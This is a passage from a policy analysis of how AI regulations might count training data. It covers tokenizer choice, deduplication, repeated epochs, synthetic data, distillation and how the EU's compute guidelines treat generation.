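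Neither document standardises the tokenizer. In the template, providers may describe their tokenization method in an optional comments field, but they don't have to.

### One training run, four counts

Suppose a law applies to models trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. A company starts from an open model that another developer trained on 8 trillion tokens. The company collects 20 trillion tokens of new text and keeps 6 trillion after filtering. It continues pre-training the model on this text, using 2 trillion of the tokens twice, so the model processes 8 trillion. Fine-tuning adds 0.1 trillion tokens of questions and answers, and the model generates 1.4 trillion more during reinforcement learning.

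| What counts | Sum (trillions of tokens) | Total | Over 15 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text collected for pre-training | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Prepared dataset, without text generated during training | 6 + 0.1 | 6.1 | No |
| Tokens processed in the company's own training | 8 + 0.1 + 1.4 | 9.5 | No |
| Tokens processed, including the base model's training | 9.5 + 8 | 17.5 | Yes |

All four definitions are defensible. The amount collected would suit a law about web scraping, and the prepared dataset is close to what the EU template requires. The last definition is the best proxy for capability because it covers all the training that shaped the model. The amount collected is the worst, because the model was never trained on 14 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens.

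The last definition is also the hardest to apply. The company needs a figure from the base model's developer, who may have published only a broad range. Adding the two numbers also assumes that both developers used similar tokenizers. If both had used SuperBPE instead of ordinary BPE, the total would fall from 17.5 trillion tokens to about 11.7 trillion, which is below the threshold.

Leaving out the prompts would barely change the count in this example, because the fine-tuning data totals only 0.1 trillion tokens. It could matter much more for models trained as agents, which may read long files and the output of other programs between short actions.

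### Bytes, characters and compressed size

A law could avoid the tokenizer problem by counting bytes of text. Schaeffer and Koyejo point out that a text has the same number of bytes whichever tokenizer is used.

Bytes also seem to describe training better than tokens do. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,300 models with tokens of different average lengths to find the best ratio of data to parameters for a given amount of compute. For English, the best ratio stayed near 60 bytes per parameter, whatever the tokenizer. In tokens, that is about 13 per parameter for a standard BPE tokenizer and 59 for one that splits text into single characters. Their largest runs used 2 × 10^21 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models. Even if it doesn't, bytes would still have the advantage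 of not depending on the tokenizer.

The number of bytes in a text still depends on its language. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the same content takes twice as many bytes in Russian as in English, and 2.6 times as many in Hindi. In one experiment, they also doubled the size of an English dataset without adding any information, by inserting a dummy byte between every pair of real ones.

Counting characters instead of bytes removes part of the gap between languages, because a Russian letter counts once even though UTF-8 stores it in two bytes. But languages differ in how much they express per character, and the French translations in Serval's test had 18% more characters than the English originals. Characters are also hard to define. Unicode, the standard list of characters, can represent "é" as one item or as a letter plus an accent, and Petrov and colleagues cite a Shan word for "you"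 that consists of one consonant and three marks, each a separate item. A law would have to specify how to count these items, and the result would have little advantage over counting bytes.

Compressed size is the most interesting alternative in theory. Compression software stores predictable text in less space, so repetitive material and padding would count for less. A language model can do this too, since better predictions allow shorter codes. Limisiewicz and colleagues measured how many bits their best models needed for each byte in several languages. Multiplying those figures by the relative number of bytes gives a rough compressed size for the same content:

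| Language | Size in bytes (English = 1) | Approximate compressed size (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 0.88 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 0.94 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 0.96 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 0.91 |

The compressed sizes are all within about 12% of the English size, although they are approximate and combine measurements from different texts. However, random characters hardly compress, so worthless noise would count almost in full. The result would also depend on the compressor. Using a language model as the compressor would make the result depend on the tokenizer again, because Schaeffer and Koyejo found that the tokenizer affects bits per byte even for untrained models.

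Compressed size could help a regulator compare datasets in different languages, but it is too complicated for a legal threshold. A threshold in bytes of UTF-8 text would be better, with separate limits for images, audio and video, because the size of a media file depends on its format and quality. A regulator could instead keep tokens and require every developer to count them with the same public tokenizer, even if their model uses a different one. Counts of the same text would then agree, but equivalent text would still take more tokens in some languages than in others, depending on the tokenizer chosen.

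## How do deduplication and repeated passes change the count?

Even with a standard tokenizer, two accurate token counts for the same training run can differ severalfold, because websites copy from one another and developers often train on the same dataset more than once. These repeats add to the count of processed tokens but not to the count of unique tokens. The gap depends on how thoroughly the developer removes copies (deduplication) and how many full passes (epochs) it makes over the remaining data.

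### Exact duplicates

The simplest form of deduplication finds documents that match character for character. Software converts each document into a short code, called a hash, and keeps one document per code. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that this step removed 66% of the documents and left 12.7 billion.

This method misses a copy if even one character has changed, and it misses long passages shared by otherwise different pages. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) therefore also searched for repeated passages. They joined the dataset into one long sequence and sorted every position by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Sorting puts passages that begin alike next to each other, so a single scan of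 the list finds every repeat.

Lee and colleagues found that repeated passages of at least 50 tokens made up 7.2% of the tokens in C4, a widely used web dataset, and 19.4% of those in a collection of news articles. One 61-word sentence appeared more than 61,000 times in C4, even though C4's creators had already deduplicated it.

### Near-duplicates

Many copies differ in only a few words. In C4, for instance, Lee and colleagues found flight advertisements that were identical except for details such as the airports and months. A common way to catch these is MinHash, and *LSHBloom* (2024) lists GPT-3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose developers used it. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, applied it to Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots, as follows:

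1. Split each document into all its runs of five consecutive words.
2. Define the similarity of two documents as the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together. If each has 100 runs and they share 80, their similarity is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67.
3. Apply 112 hash functions to each document's runs and keep the smallest value from each function. For any one function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals their similarity, so the software can compare short lists of numbers instead of whole documents.
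4. Divide the 112 values into 14 groups of eight. Treat two documents as duplicates if all eight values match in at least one group.
5. Link the duplicates into clusters and keep one randomly chosen document from each.

With these settings, the chance of flagging a pair with similarity s is 1 − (1 − s^8)^14. This is about 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and over 99.9% at 0.9. Other settings would change these probabilities and therefore the count.

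Some developers instead use a Bloom filter, a compact record of the text already processed. The software goes through the documents in order and discards text that is already in the record. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes building the DCLM dataset this way, and *FLUX* (2026) applies the method to two recent Common Crawl snapshots. If the filter has too little memory, it also discards some text that is not a duplicate.

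The share removed varies enormously:

| Dataset | Method | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | MinHash | 3% of documents |
| News articles (Lee and colleagues) | MinHash | 14% of documents |
| Olmo 3, after exact deduplication | MinHash | 24% of remaining documents |
| *FLUX*, two snapshots | Bloom filter | 34% of tokens |
| FineWeb, each snapshot separately | MinHash | 44% of tokens (36 trillion to 20 trillion) |
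| FineWeb, all 96 snapshots together | MinHash | 89% of tokens (36 trillion to 4 trillion) |

The two FineWeb rows start from the same text and use the same settings. They differ only in whether the software compares pages across snapshots, which changes the count fivefold.

The share of text that deduplication removes also depends on the source. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) reports that one MinHash recipe removed 22.4% of an Armenian collection but 0.9% of a Russian one gathered by the same crawler. The measurement was fairly reproducible, since a second tool with closely matched settings flagged 23.5% of the Armenian documents. A regulator that prescribed the method and the scope of the comparison could probably get consistent figures.

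Without such a rule, calling a dataset "deduplicated" gives little information about how much repetition remains. *UltraData-Code* (2026), a collection of computer code, keeps half of the files in each group of near-duplicates by design. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) estimates that DCLM contains 3.8 trillion tokens but only 1.0 trillion unique ones, because DCLM's creators deduplicated it in separate pieces. A developer who runs a single epoch on DCLM therefore trains on the average passage nearly four times.

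### Duplicates in meaning

A paraphrase or translation may not share any five-word run with the original. To find such copies, developers use a separate model to convert each document into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. They group the embeddings into clusters, compare pairs within each cluster and remove documents that are too similar to another in the cluster.

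*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes deduplicating NVIDIA's video training data by sorting the clips into 10,000 clusters and removing about 30% of the data. In web text, *CuraWeb* (2026) reports clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents, with duplication rates as high as 99.96%, even after ordinary near-duplicate removal.

Whether two texts are duplicates in meaning depends on the model, which complicates a legal definition. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) made altered and translated versions of 1,000 texts and measured how each version would adjust a model's parameters. In weak models, a text and its translation often produced adjustments no more alike than those from two unrelated texts. In stronger models, the adjustments were much more similar, so the translation taught the model less that was new.

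Kazdan and colleagues also derive a rough limit on the number of effectively independent examples in a dataset. The limit is K ÷ ρ, where K is the number of distinct meanings in the dataset and ρ is the overlap between what two versions of the same meaning teach. With a billion meanings, the limit is 5 billion examples for a weak model with ρ = 0.2 and 1.25 billion for a strong one with ρ = 0.8. The theory is simplified, and their training experiments used small models and exact copies. But if the theory is even roughly right, the same dataset has a smaller effective size for a more capable model, and no single count of unique tokens by meaning would suit every developer.

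### Smaller datasets and better models

Deduplication lowers the token count and can improve the model. Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 dataset and on deduplicated versions of it, for about two epochs each. The models trained on deduplicated text generally predicted new text as well as the model trained on the original, or better. They also copied much less. After one epoch, 1.9% of the original model's unprompted output came from long passages in its training data, compared with less than 0.2% for the others.

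More deduplication does not always produce better training data. Penedo and colleagues compared versions of FineWeb by training 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each. Models trained on the 20-trillion-token version, which was deduplicated within each snapshot, performed better than those trained on the original 36 trillion. Deduplicating across all snapshots left 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on that version performed hardly better than those trained on the original.

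To find out why, they examined a 2013 snapshot from which deduplication had removed about 90% of the text. They deduplicated the removed text on its own and trained a model on it. This model beat one trained on the surviving text, which had more advertisements and lists of keywords. Apparently, pages that remain online or get copied for years are often better than pages that appear once. *FineWeb2* (2025) uses this by recording how many copies each document had and repeating some documents accordingly, which improved results even in languages where deduplication itself helped little or not at all.

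In the FineWeb comparison, a threshold on dataset size would count the 36-trillion-token version as the largest, although the 20-trillion-token version produced the better model. A threshold on processed tokens would not distinguish the three models, because each processed 350 billion.

### Repeating a small part of the data

Uneven repetition can significantly harm a model's performance. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models of various sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small subset repeated many times. They varied the size of the subset and the number of repeats while keeping its share at 10%.

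Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating a subset of the training data did the most harm at an intermediate number of repeats. A few repeats of a large subset did little harm, as did a very large number of repeats of a tiny one. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as one half its size. They suspect that the harm peaks when the model can only just memorize the subset, which uses up much of its capacity. The ability to copy a passage from earlier in the prompt suffered most. With only 3% repeated data, the worst setting cut performance on a copying test to that of a model a third of the size, but raised overall prediction error no more than a 15% reduction in model size would.

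Token counts barely reflect the harm from repeated data. The damaged 800-million-parameter model processed 100 billion tokens, about 90.1 billion of them unique. Repeating 1% of the data ten times would do less harm, but the processed total would be the same and the unique count only slightly higher, at 91 billion.

All the models in that study trained on the same amount of data, so the small ones were heavily overtrained for their size. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with data scaled to model size, again with 10% repeated tokens. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, performed worst at around 155 repeats, where it only matched a model trained without repeats on 67% of the compute, so 33% was wasted. The worst case for their smallest model wasted 19%. Frontier models are hundreds of times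 larger than these, so it is unclear how far the waste keeps growing with model size.

### What a repeated pass is worth

Repeating the whole dataset a few times is much less harmful. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models, the largest with nearly 9 billion parameters. One of the largest, trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens, had a prediction error only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

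They summarize the value of repetition in a formula:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one fewer than the number of epochs. D′ is the amount of fresh data that would be as useful as the unique tokens and their repeats together. R* is a constant that Muennighoff and colleagues estimated at 15.39 by fitting the formula to 182 of their runs. The formula assumes that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, about 6% with this constant.

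For a dataset of 3 trillion unique tokens and four epochs, R is 3 and the sum is

3 + 3 × 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) ≈ 11.2 trillion tokens.

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Average value per processed token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 trillion | 3 trillion | 100% |
| 4 | 12 trillion | 11.2 trillion | 93% |
| 10 | 30 trillion | 23.4 trillion | 78% |
| 40 | 120 trillion | 45.5 trillion | 38% |
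| 100 | 300 trillion | 49.1 trillion | 16% |

However long training lasts, the data is never worth more than about 49 trillion fresh tokens. The European Commission's example model processed 10 trillion tokens by repeating 61 billion, which under the formula would be worth only about 1 trillion fresh tokens.

The lower rows of the table probably overstate the benefit of repetition. In the formula, this benefit can fall to zero but never become negative, and Muennighoff and colleagues excluded from the fit some runs in which extra epochs had made the model worse. They acknowledge that the formula badly underestimates the error of models that fail in this way, such as some trained for 44 epochs.

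### Newer work on limited data

Research from 2025 and 2026 again accounts for the harm from repetition. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) treat repeated tokens as useful but add a penalty for overfitting, which is when a model memorizes its training data at the expense of performance on new text. In the simplest version, the penalty is proportional to R × P ÷ U, where P is again the number of parameters, so doubling the model's size or halving the unique data doubles the penalty. This version fitted the 2023 study's published results better than the 2023 formula did.

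Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats by comparing each repeated run with runs on fresh data. A token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. After that, the value fell much faster than in the older formula. Under that formula, repeated tokens average half the value of fresh ones at around 25 epochs. Chai and Xiong found that this happened at four to five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten epochs for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. With a billion unique tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best at about 15 epochs and one with 2 billion at about four.

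The experiments used small models and no regularization (techniques that discourage memorization), so the exact numbers may not carry over. The formula for the harm from repeating data also depends on the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, which is low for many large training runs. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained for four passes over 4 trillion tokens, the predicted harm is too small for the experiments to detect. A few epochs probably do almost no harm in frontier training runs.

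Better training methods can also get more out of the same text. One is stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times the usual setting cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined regularization, repeated epochs and larger models with ensembles, in which several separately trained models make predictions together. At its estimated limit, this approach performed as well with 200 million tokens as a standard recipe would with 5.17 times as much data. A single model one-eighth the size could then keep 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

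Diffusion language models once seemed to have a special advantage when training data is repeated. The usual kind learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, rather than to predict the next token. Different tokens are hidden in each epoch, so repeating a text gives the model a partly new task. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that these models benefit from many more repeats than next-token models do, and outperform them when data is scarce and compute is plentiful.

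Later work attributes most of this advantage to weak regularization in the ordinary models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained both kinds of model on 100 million unique tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42, respectively. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise attributes the benefit mainly to hiding tokens, which developers can also do with ordinary models. Xu and colleagues combined this with strong weight decay and estimated that it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data.

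A data threshold would miss all these capability gains, because none of them adds unique tokens and some don't need extra epochs either.

### The supply of human text

Developers repeat data largely because their compute is growing faster than the supply of good text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that training datasets will equal the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train models on more data than is optimal for their size. High-quality public text may already be used up. Chudnovsky and colleagues write that frontier developers have exhausted it.

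*Nemotron-CC* had 4.4 trillion tokens of English text written by people after deduplication across 99 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024. Kazdan and colleagues put the training data for Meta's Llama 4 models at up to 40 trillion tokens, about nine times as much. Developers also use books, code, other languages and pages they collect themselves, which delays the need to repeat text. But a developer who keeps only the best tenth of a dataset has to repeat it sooner.

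A run of 15 trillion tokens would need 15 passes over DCLM's unique text, but only three and a half over *Nemotron-CC*'s. *Nemotron-H* (2025), a paper on an NVIDIA model family, explains that NVIDIA built the larger dataset partly to allow runs of that length without exceeding four to eight passes. Developers also use synthetic text to increase the supply. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA had a model rephrase web pages and counted the resulting 2.1 trillion tokens as new.

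### Unique or processed tokens?

Suppose three developers train models of the same size on 16 trillion processed tokens each. The last column uses the 2023 formula.

| Developer | Unique tokens | Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 trillion | 1 | 16 trillion | 16 trillion |
| B | 4 trillion | 4 | 16 trillion | 14.9 trillion |
| C | 0.4 trillion | 40 | 16 trillion | 6.1 trillion |

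A threshold of 15 trillion unique tokens would cover only A, although B's model should be almost as good. A threshold of 15 trillion processed tokens would cover all three, including C, whose data is worth far less than the same number of unique tokens. If crossing the threshold leads only to further tests, missing B is a worse mistake than including C. C is also unlikely, because a developer with that much compute would normally do better to find more data or train a larger model for fewer epochs.

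The number of processed tokens is a better measure of learning than the number of unique tokens for runs of up to about four epochs, and it is simple to define once the tokenizer is fixed. Unique token counts will probably become less informative as human text runs short, because leading developers could end up with similar amounts of it and still train very different models.

The unique count is still worth collecting alongside the processed count. Dividing processed tokens by unique tokens gives the average number of passes, and a regulator could discount the total when that average is high. The law would have to prescribe how to deduplicate, since the text behind FineWeb could count as 20 trillion or 4 trillion unique tokens depending on the method.

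Ranking models by processed tokens can still put them in the wrong order when they differ in size. Lovelace and colleagues trained several models with the same compute and the same 500 million unique tokens. One model with 700 million parameters made ten passes over the data, processing 5 billion tokens. Another with 2.2 billion parameters made three passes, processing 1.5 billion. The larger model was clearly better at predicting new text, though it had processed less than a third as many tokens.

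## How should synthetic data and distillation be counted?

Synthetic text, which a model writes, now makes up a large share of some training sets. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its developers sampled those tokens from a 20-trillion-token mix, for which they generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. If all the synthetic tokens entered the mix and the sample kept the same proportions, people wrote only about 10 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens. A 15-trillion-token threshold would then cover Trinity Large only if synthetic tokens count.

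Training on a synthetic token takes as much compute as training on a human-written one, so the simplest rule is to count both. However, this makes the total a less accurate measure of capability. Billions of synthetic tokens can add less capability than a much smaller amount of new human-written text, and a thousand well-chosen examples from a stronger model can double a model's score on a hard test.

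### How developers make synthetic text

Developers use four main methods, often in combination:

- Rewriting: a model restates an existing document or puts it into another form. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, show a sentence about the origin of the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, that their generator turned into a question and answer.
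- Generating new text: a model writes a document from a topic or a few keywords. The facts come from the generator's parameters instead of a source document, and so do the mistakes.
- Filtering: a model produces many samples, and the developer scores them and trains on the best few.
- Distillation: a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", usually a stronger model. The student can train on the teacher's finished text or on its probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities, called soft labels, carry more information per token than the text alone.

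### Mixing synthetic and human text

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, trained on different mixtures of web text and text generated by a 7-billion-parameter model. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training only on web text. Training only on generated textbooks gave worse results than training only on web text, and a mixture with one-third textbooks did better than web text alone only after about 20 billion tokens.

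These experiments used unfiltered web text, so they probably overstate the benefit of synthetic data. Frontier developers filter their web text heavily, so they have less to gain from cleaning it up by rewriting. Kang and colleagues also found that a high share of synthetic text worked less well for larger models.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used filtered web text. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. A model trained on DCLM, the best of the web datasets they tried, scored 13.77. The other models trained on web pages that a small generator had rewritten in one of four formats, either alone or mixed half and half with filtered web text:

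| Format of the rewritten text | Synthetic only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Mixing clearly helped in three formats, but the difference for maths problems was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Some of the improvement over DCLM may also come from making the training text look more like the tests. In a more detailed comparison, the table format raised the score on one reading test by nearly 19 points but lowered scores on two tests of common sense.

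The two studies disagree about the best proportion of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found the lowest error at around 30%, whereas Niklaus and colleagues found gains at every share from 10% to 90%, with the largest between 60% and 80%. The studies used different generators, web text and measures of success, so both results could be right. A law could not sensibly set a fixed conversion rate between synthetic and human tokens on this evidence.

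Both studies found that a bigger generator is not necessarily better. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a generator with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion brought no further improvement. Niklaus and colleagues found that a generator with about 1 billion parameters was enough for most formats, even when the model being trained had 6.2 billion. Much of the benefit of rewriting therefore seems to come from presenting the same information in a more useful form rather than from copying a stronger model's abilities.

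### When human text is scarce

Other experiments start with very little human text and measure how far rewriting can extend it. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started with 200 million tokens of web text, in 164,000 documents, to train a model with 300 million parameters. A larger model rewrote each document 32 times. After careful tuning, the added text lowered prediction error as much as increasing the human text by a factor of 1.48 would have.

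The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, so the generator produced about

164,000 × 32 × 708 ≈ 3.7 billion tokens.

The 3.7 billion synthetic tokens helped about as much as 96 million additional human tokens would have. The near-duplicate removal described in the previous section would probably leave most of the rewrites in place, because they use different words. The count of unique tokens would then rise almost twentyfold, while the benefit would be the same as from increasing the human text by less than half.

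A different method produced a bigger gain from fewer tokens. Kim and colleagues split each document into pieces and had the generator insert an explanation of how each piece follows from the text before it. This added about 2.2 billion tokens and had the same effect as using 1.80 times as much human text.

Yu and Xiong made rewriting more effective by adapting it to the model being trained. They trained models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters on 0.8 to 4 billion tokens of human text. Whenever a model stopped improving, they retrained the generator to favour text that model could still learn from. They measured the result in "effective tokens", the same idea as the equivalent fresh tokens in the previous section. Their method yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repeating the human text. The two larger models beat models trained on an equivalent amount of fresh text.

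Regulators would find effective tokens more useful than a raw token count, but a developer can only measure them by training comparison models on fresh text. Doing so is affordable for a model with 2 billion parameters but hardly practical for a frontier model.

### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues warned in 2023 that synthetic data could cause "model collapse". If each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output, rare words and ideas disappear first, and eventually the text degenerates. Dohmatob and colleagues later found signs of collapse in a small model when just 1% of the training data was synthetic.

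The main reply is that developers add synthetic text to human text instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that errors stop building up if every generation keeps the original human data. Kang and colleagues, who tested only one round of training, found no degradation from rewritten text, but generated textbooks caused some of the predicted harm even in mixtures. Mixing in human data seems to prevent most of the problem, so collapse is not a good reason to leave synthetic tokens out of a count.

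### The compute behind a synthetic token

Synthetic data also complicates compute thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, identifies three uses of compute behind a synthetic token: training the generator, running it to write the token, and training the new model on the token. Human text involves only the last.

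Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out the first two for ordinary synthetic text. A developer can store the text and use it to train many different models, so they treat generating it as creating a dataset, separate from training. They also note that the compute used per token depends on how selective the developer is. A developer who keeps the best of 100 answers may use ten times as much compute as one who keeps the best of 10, even if the resulting text is identical. An auditor may be unable to tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic or which model wrote them. UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer, contains the output of 17 models, many of them closed models whose developers have not disclosed their compute.

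They would count generation when the data depends on the current state of the model in training, because the developer can't easily reuse that data elsewhere. Soft labels are one of their examples. Yu and Xiong's method would probably count too, since it keeps adapting the generator to what the model has yet to learn.

The European Commission took the opposite view in its 2025 guidelines. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards cumulative training compute, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this fits poorly with their advice. Under the guidelines, a provider assessing whether its model poses systemic risk must include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to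 find those 10.

The guidelines make several exceptions. Providers need not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be indistinguishable from other public data
- failed experiments in generating data, if the provider discards the results
- training the parent model in distillation.

Compute used to generate synthetic data also doesn't count towards the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, which includes only compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

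The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. Otherwise, a developer could use less compute for training and more for producing and selecting better data, and the model could improve while its official compute fell. But because public data is exempt, publishing a dataset can change the official compute of a model trained on it, even though the model stays the same.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, the paper Microsoft filed in Germany, asked the EU to drop this requirement shortly before the guidelines came out. It argues that synthetic datasets rarely end up in the final training mix in full, and that isolating the compute used to generate the part that does is "technically infeasible".

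This objection is reasonable for old datasets that several teams have filtered and merged, but "infeasible" is too strong for new ones. Niklaus and colleagues reported the token count and GPU time for their own dataset, FinePhrase, and a company could keep similar records. A company that counted everything it generated for a dataset would not need to trace individual passages, and the guidelines accept estimates within 30%. Counting is harder for datasets bought from other companies and text from closed models, where the developer may not know the generator's size.

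### How much generation adds

A rough formula, based on the earlier figures of 2 FLOP per parameter to write a token and 6 to train on one, shows when the dispute matters. For the synthetic part of a dataset,

generation compute ÷ training compute ≈ (k × G) ÷ (3 × P)

where k is the number of tokens generated for each one kept, G is the generator's active parameters and P is the new model's. The formula leaves out the compute the generator uses to read its prompts.

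Generating synthetic data takes negligible compute when the generator is small and filtering is light. FinePhrase contains 486 billion tokens from a generator with 1.7 billion parameters, which took about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP. REWIRE, an older synthetic dataset, has 400 billion tokens from a model with 70 billion parameters, which took about 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Both are under 1% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. FinePhrase produced better models than REWIRE with about one twenty-fourth of the GPU time, so generation compute would have been a misleading guide to the value of these two datasets.

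Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training the model when the generator is large and the developer discards most of its output. Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 8 trillion human-written tokens and 2 trillion synthetic ones. A generator with 200 billion parameters wrote 20 trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best tenth, as in the Commission's example. Training takes 6 × 50 billion × 10 trillion = 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and generation takes 2 × 200 billion × 20 trillion = 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

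| What counts | Total | Threshold | Over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, following Erben and colleagues | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Compute under the guidelines, private synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| Compute under the guidelines, public synthetic data | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Human tokens only | 8 trillion | 15 trillion | No |
| All tokens used in training | 10 trillion | 15 trillion | No |
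| Human tokens and all generated tokens | 28 trillion | 15 trillion | Yes |

Counting the tokens used in training avoids most of the accounting problem. The developer knows this number without knowing the generator's size, the rejection rate or whether anyone published the data. In the Commission's example, the count covers only the 10 selected samples. But it would be the same if the developer had picked those 10 at random, so it doesn't reflect any improvement from selection.

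Adding the 90 discarded samples would be a poor remedy. Developers also discard most of the human text they collect, as explained above, so it would be hard to justify counting discarded synthetic text but not discarded web text. Counting the discarded samples would also give a developer with a poor generator a higher total than one with a good generator, because a poor generator produces more samples that have to be discarded.

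Excluding synthetic tokens would be worse still, because a developer could drop below the threshold by replacing human text with rewritten text, even though the model might improve.

### Small datasets with large effects

The most serious problem for a token count is distillation with very little data. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 with its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned smaller models from other companies on them. One of these, based on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition. The same base model reached only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

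Even at an average of 10,000 tokens each, 800,000 examples would total 8 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the 18 trillion used to pre-train Qwen2.5. The compute figure also includes very little of the teacher's contribution. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so generating 8 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Pre-training its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 5,000 times as much, but the Commission's guidelines exempt that compute.

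Two later projects got large gains from about a thousand examples each. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,000 questions for *s1* (2025) and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning on these questions, with worked solutions from a Google reasoning model, took 26 minutes on 16 chips. *LIMO* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 817 examples.

Reinforcement learning can need even less outside data. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes a small maths model trained on a single problem, with rewards for correct answers. The model in *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses no outside problems. It invents its own programming tasks and tries to solve them, and a program checks its answers by running code.

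| Experiment | Starting model | Outside examples | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s1* | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| *LIMO* | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 | AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| One training example | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | MATH-500 | 36.0% | 73.6% |
| *Absolute Zero* | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0 | Coding and maths average | 40.2% | 50.4% |

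The two AIME baselines differ because the projects tested the same starting model in different ways. The test has only 30 problems, so the *s1* result is a rise from 8 correct answers to 17, two of which depended on making the model think longer before it answered. The gains are still too large to dismiss.

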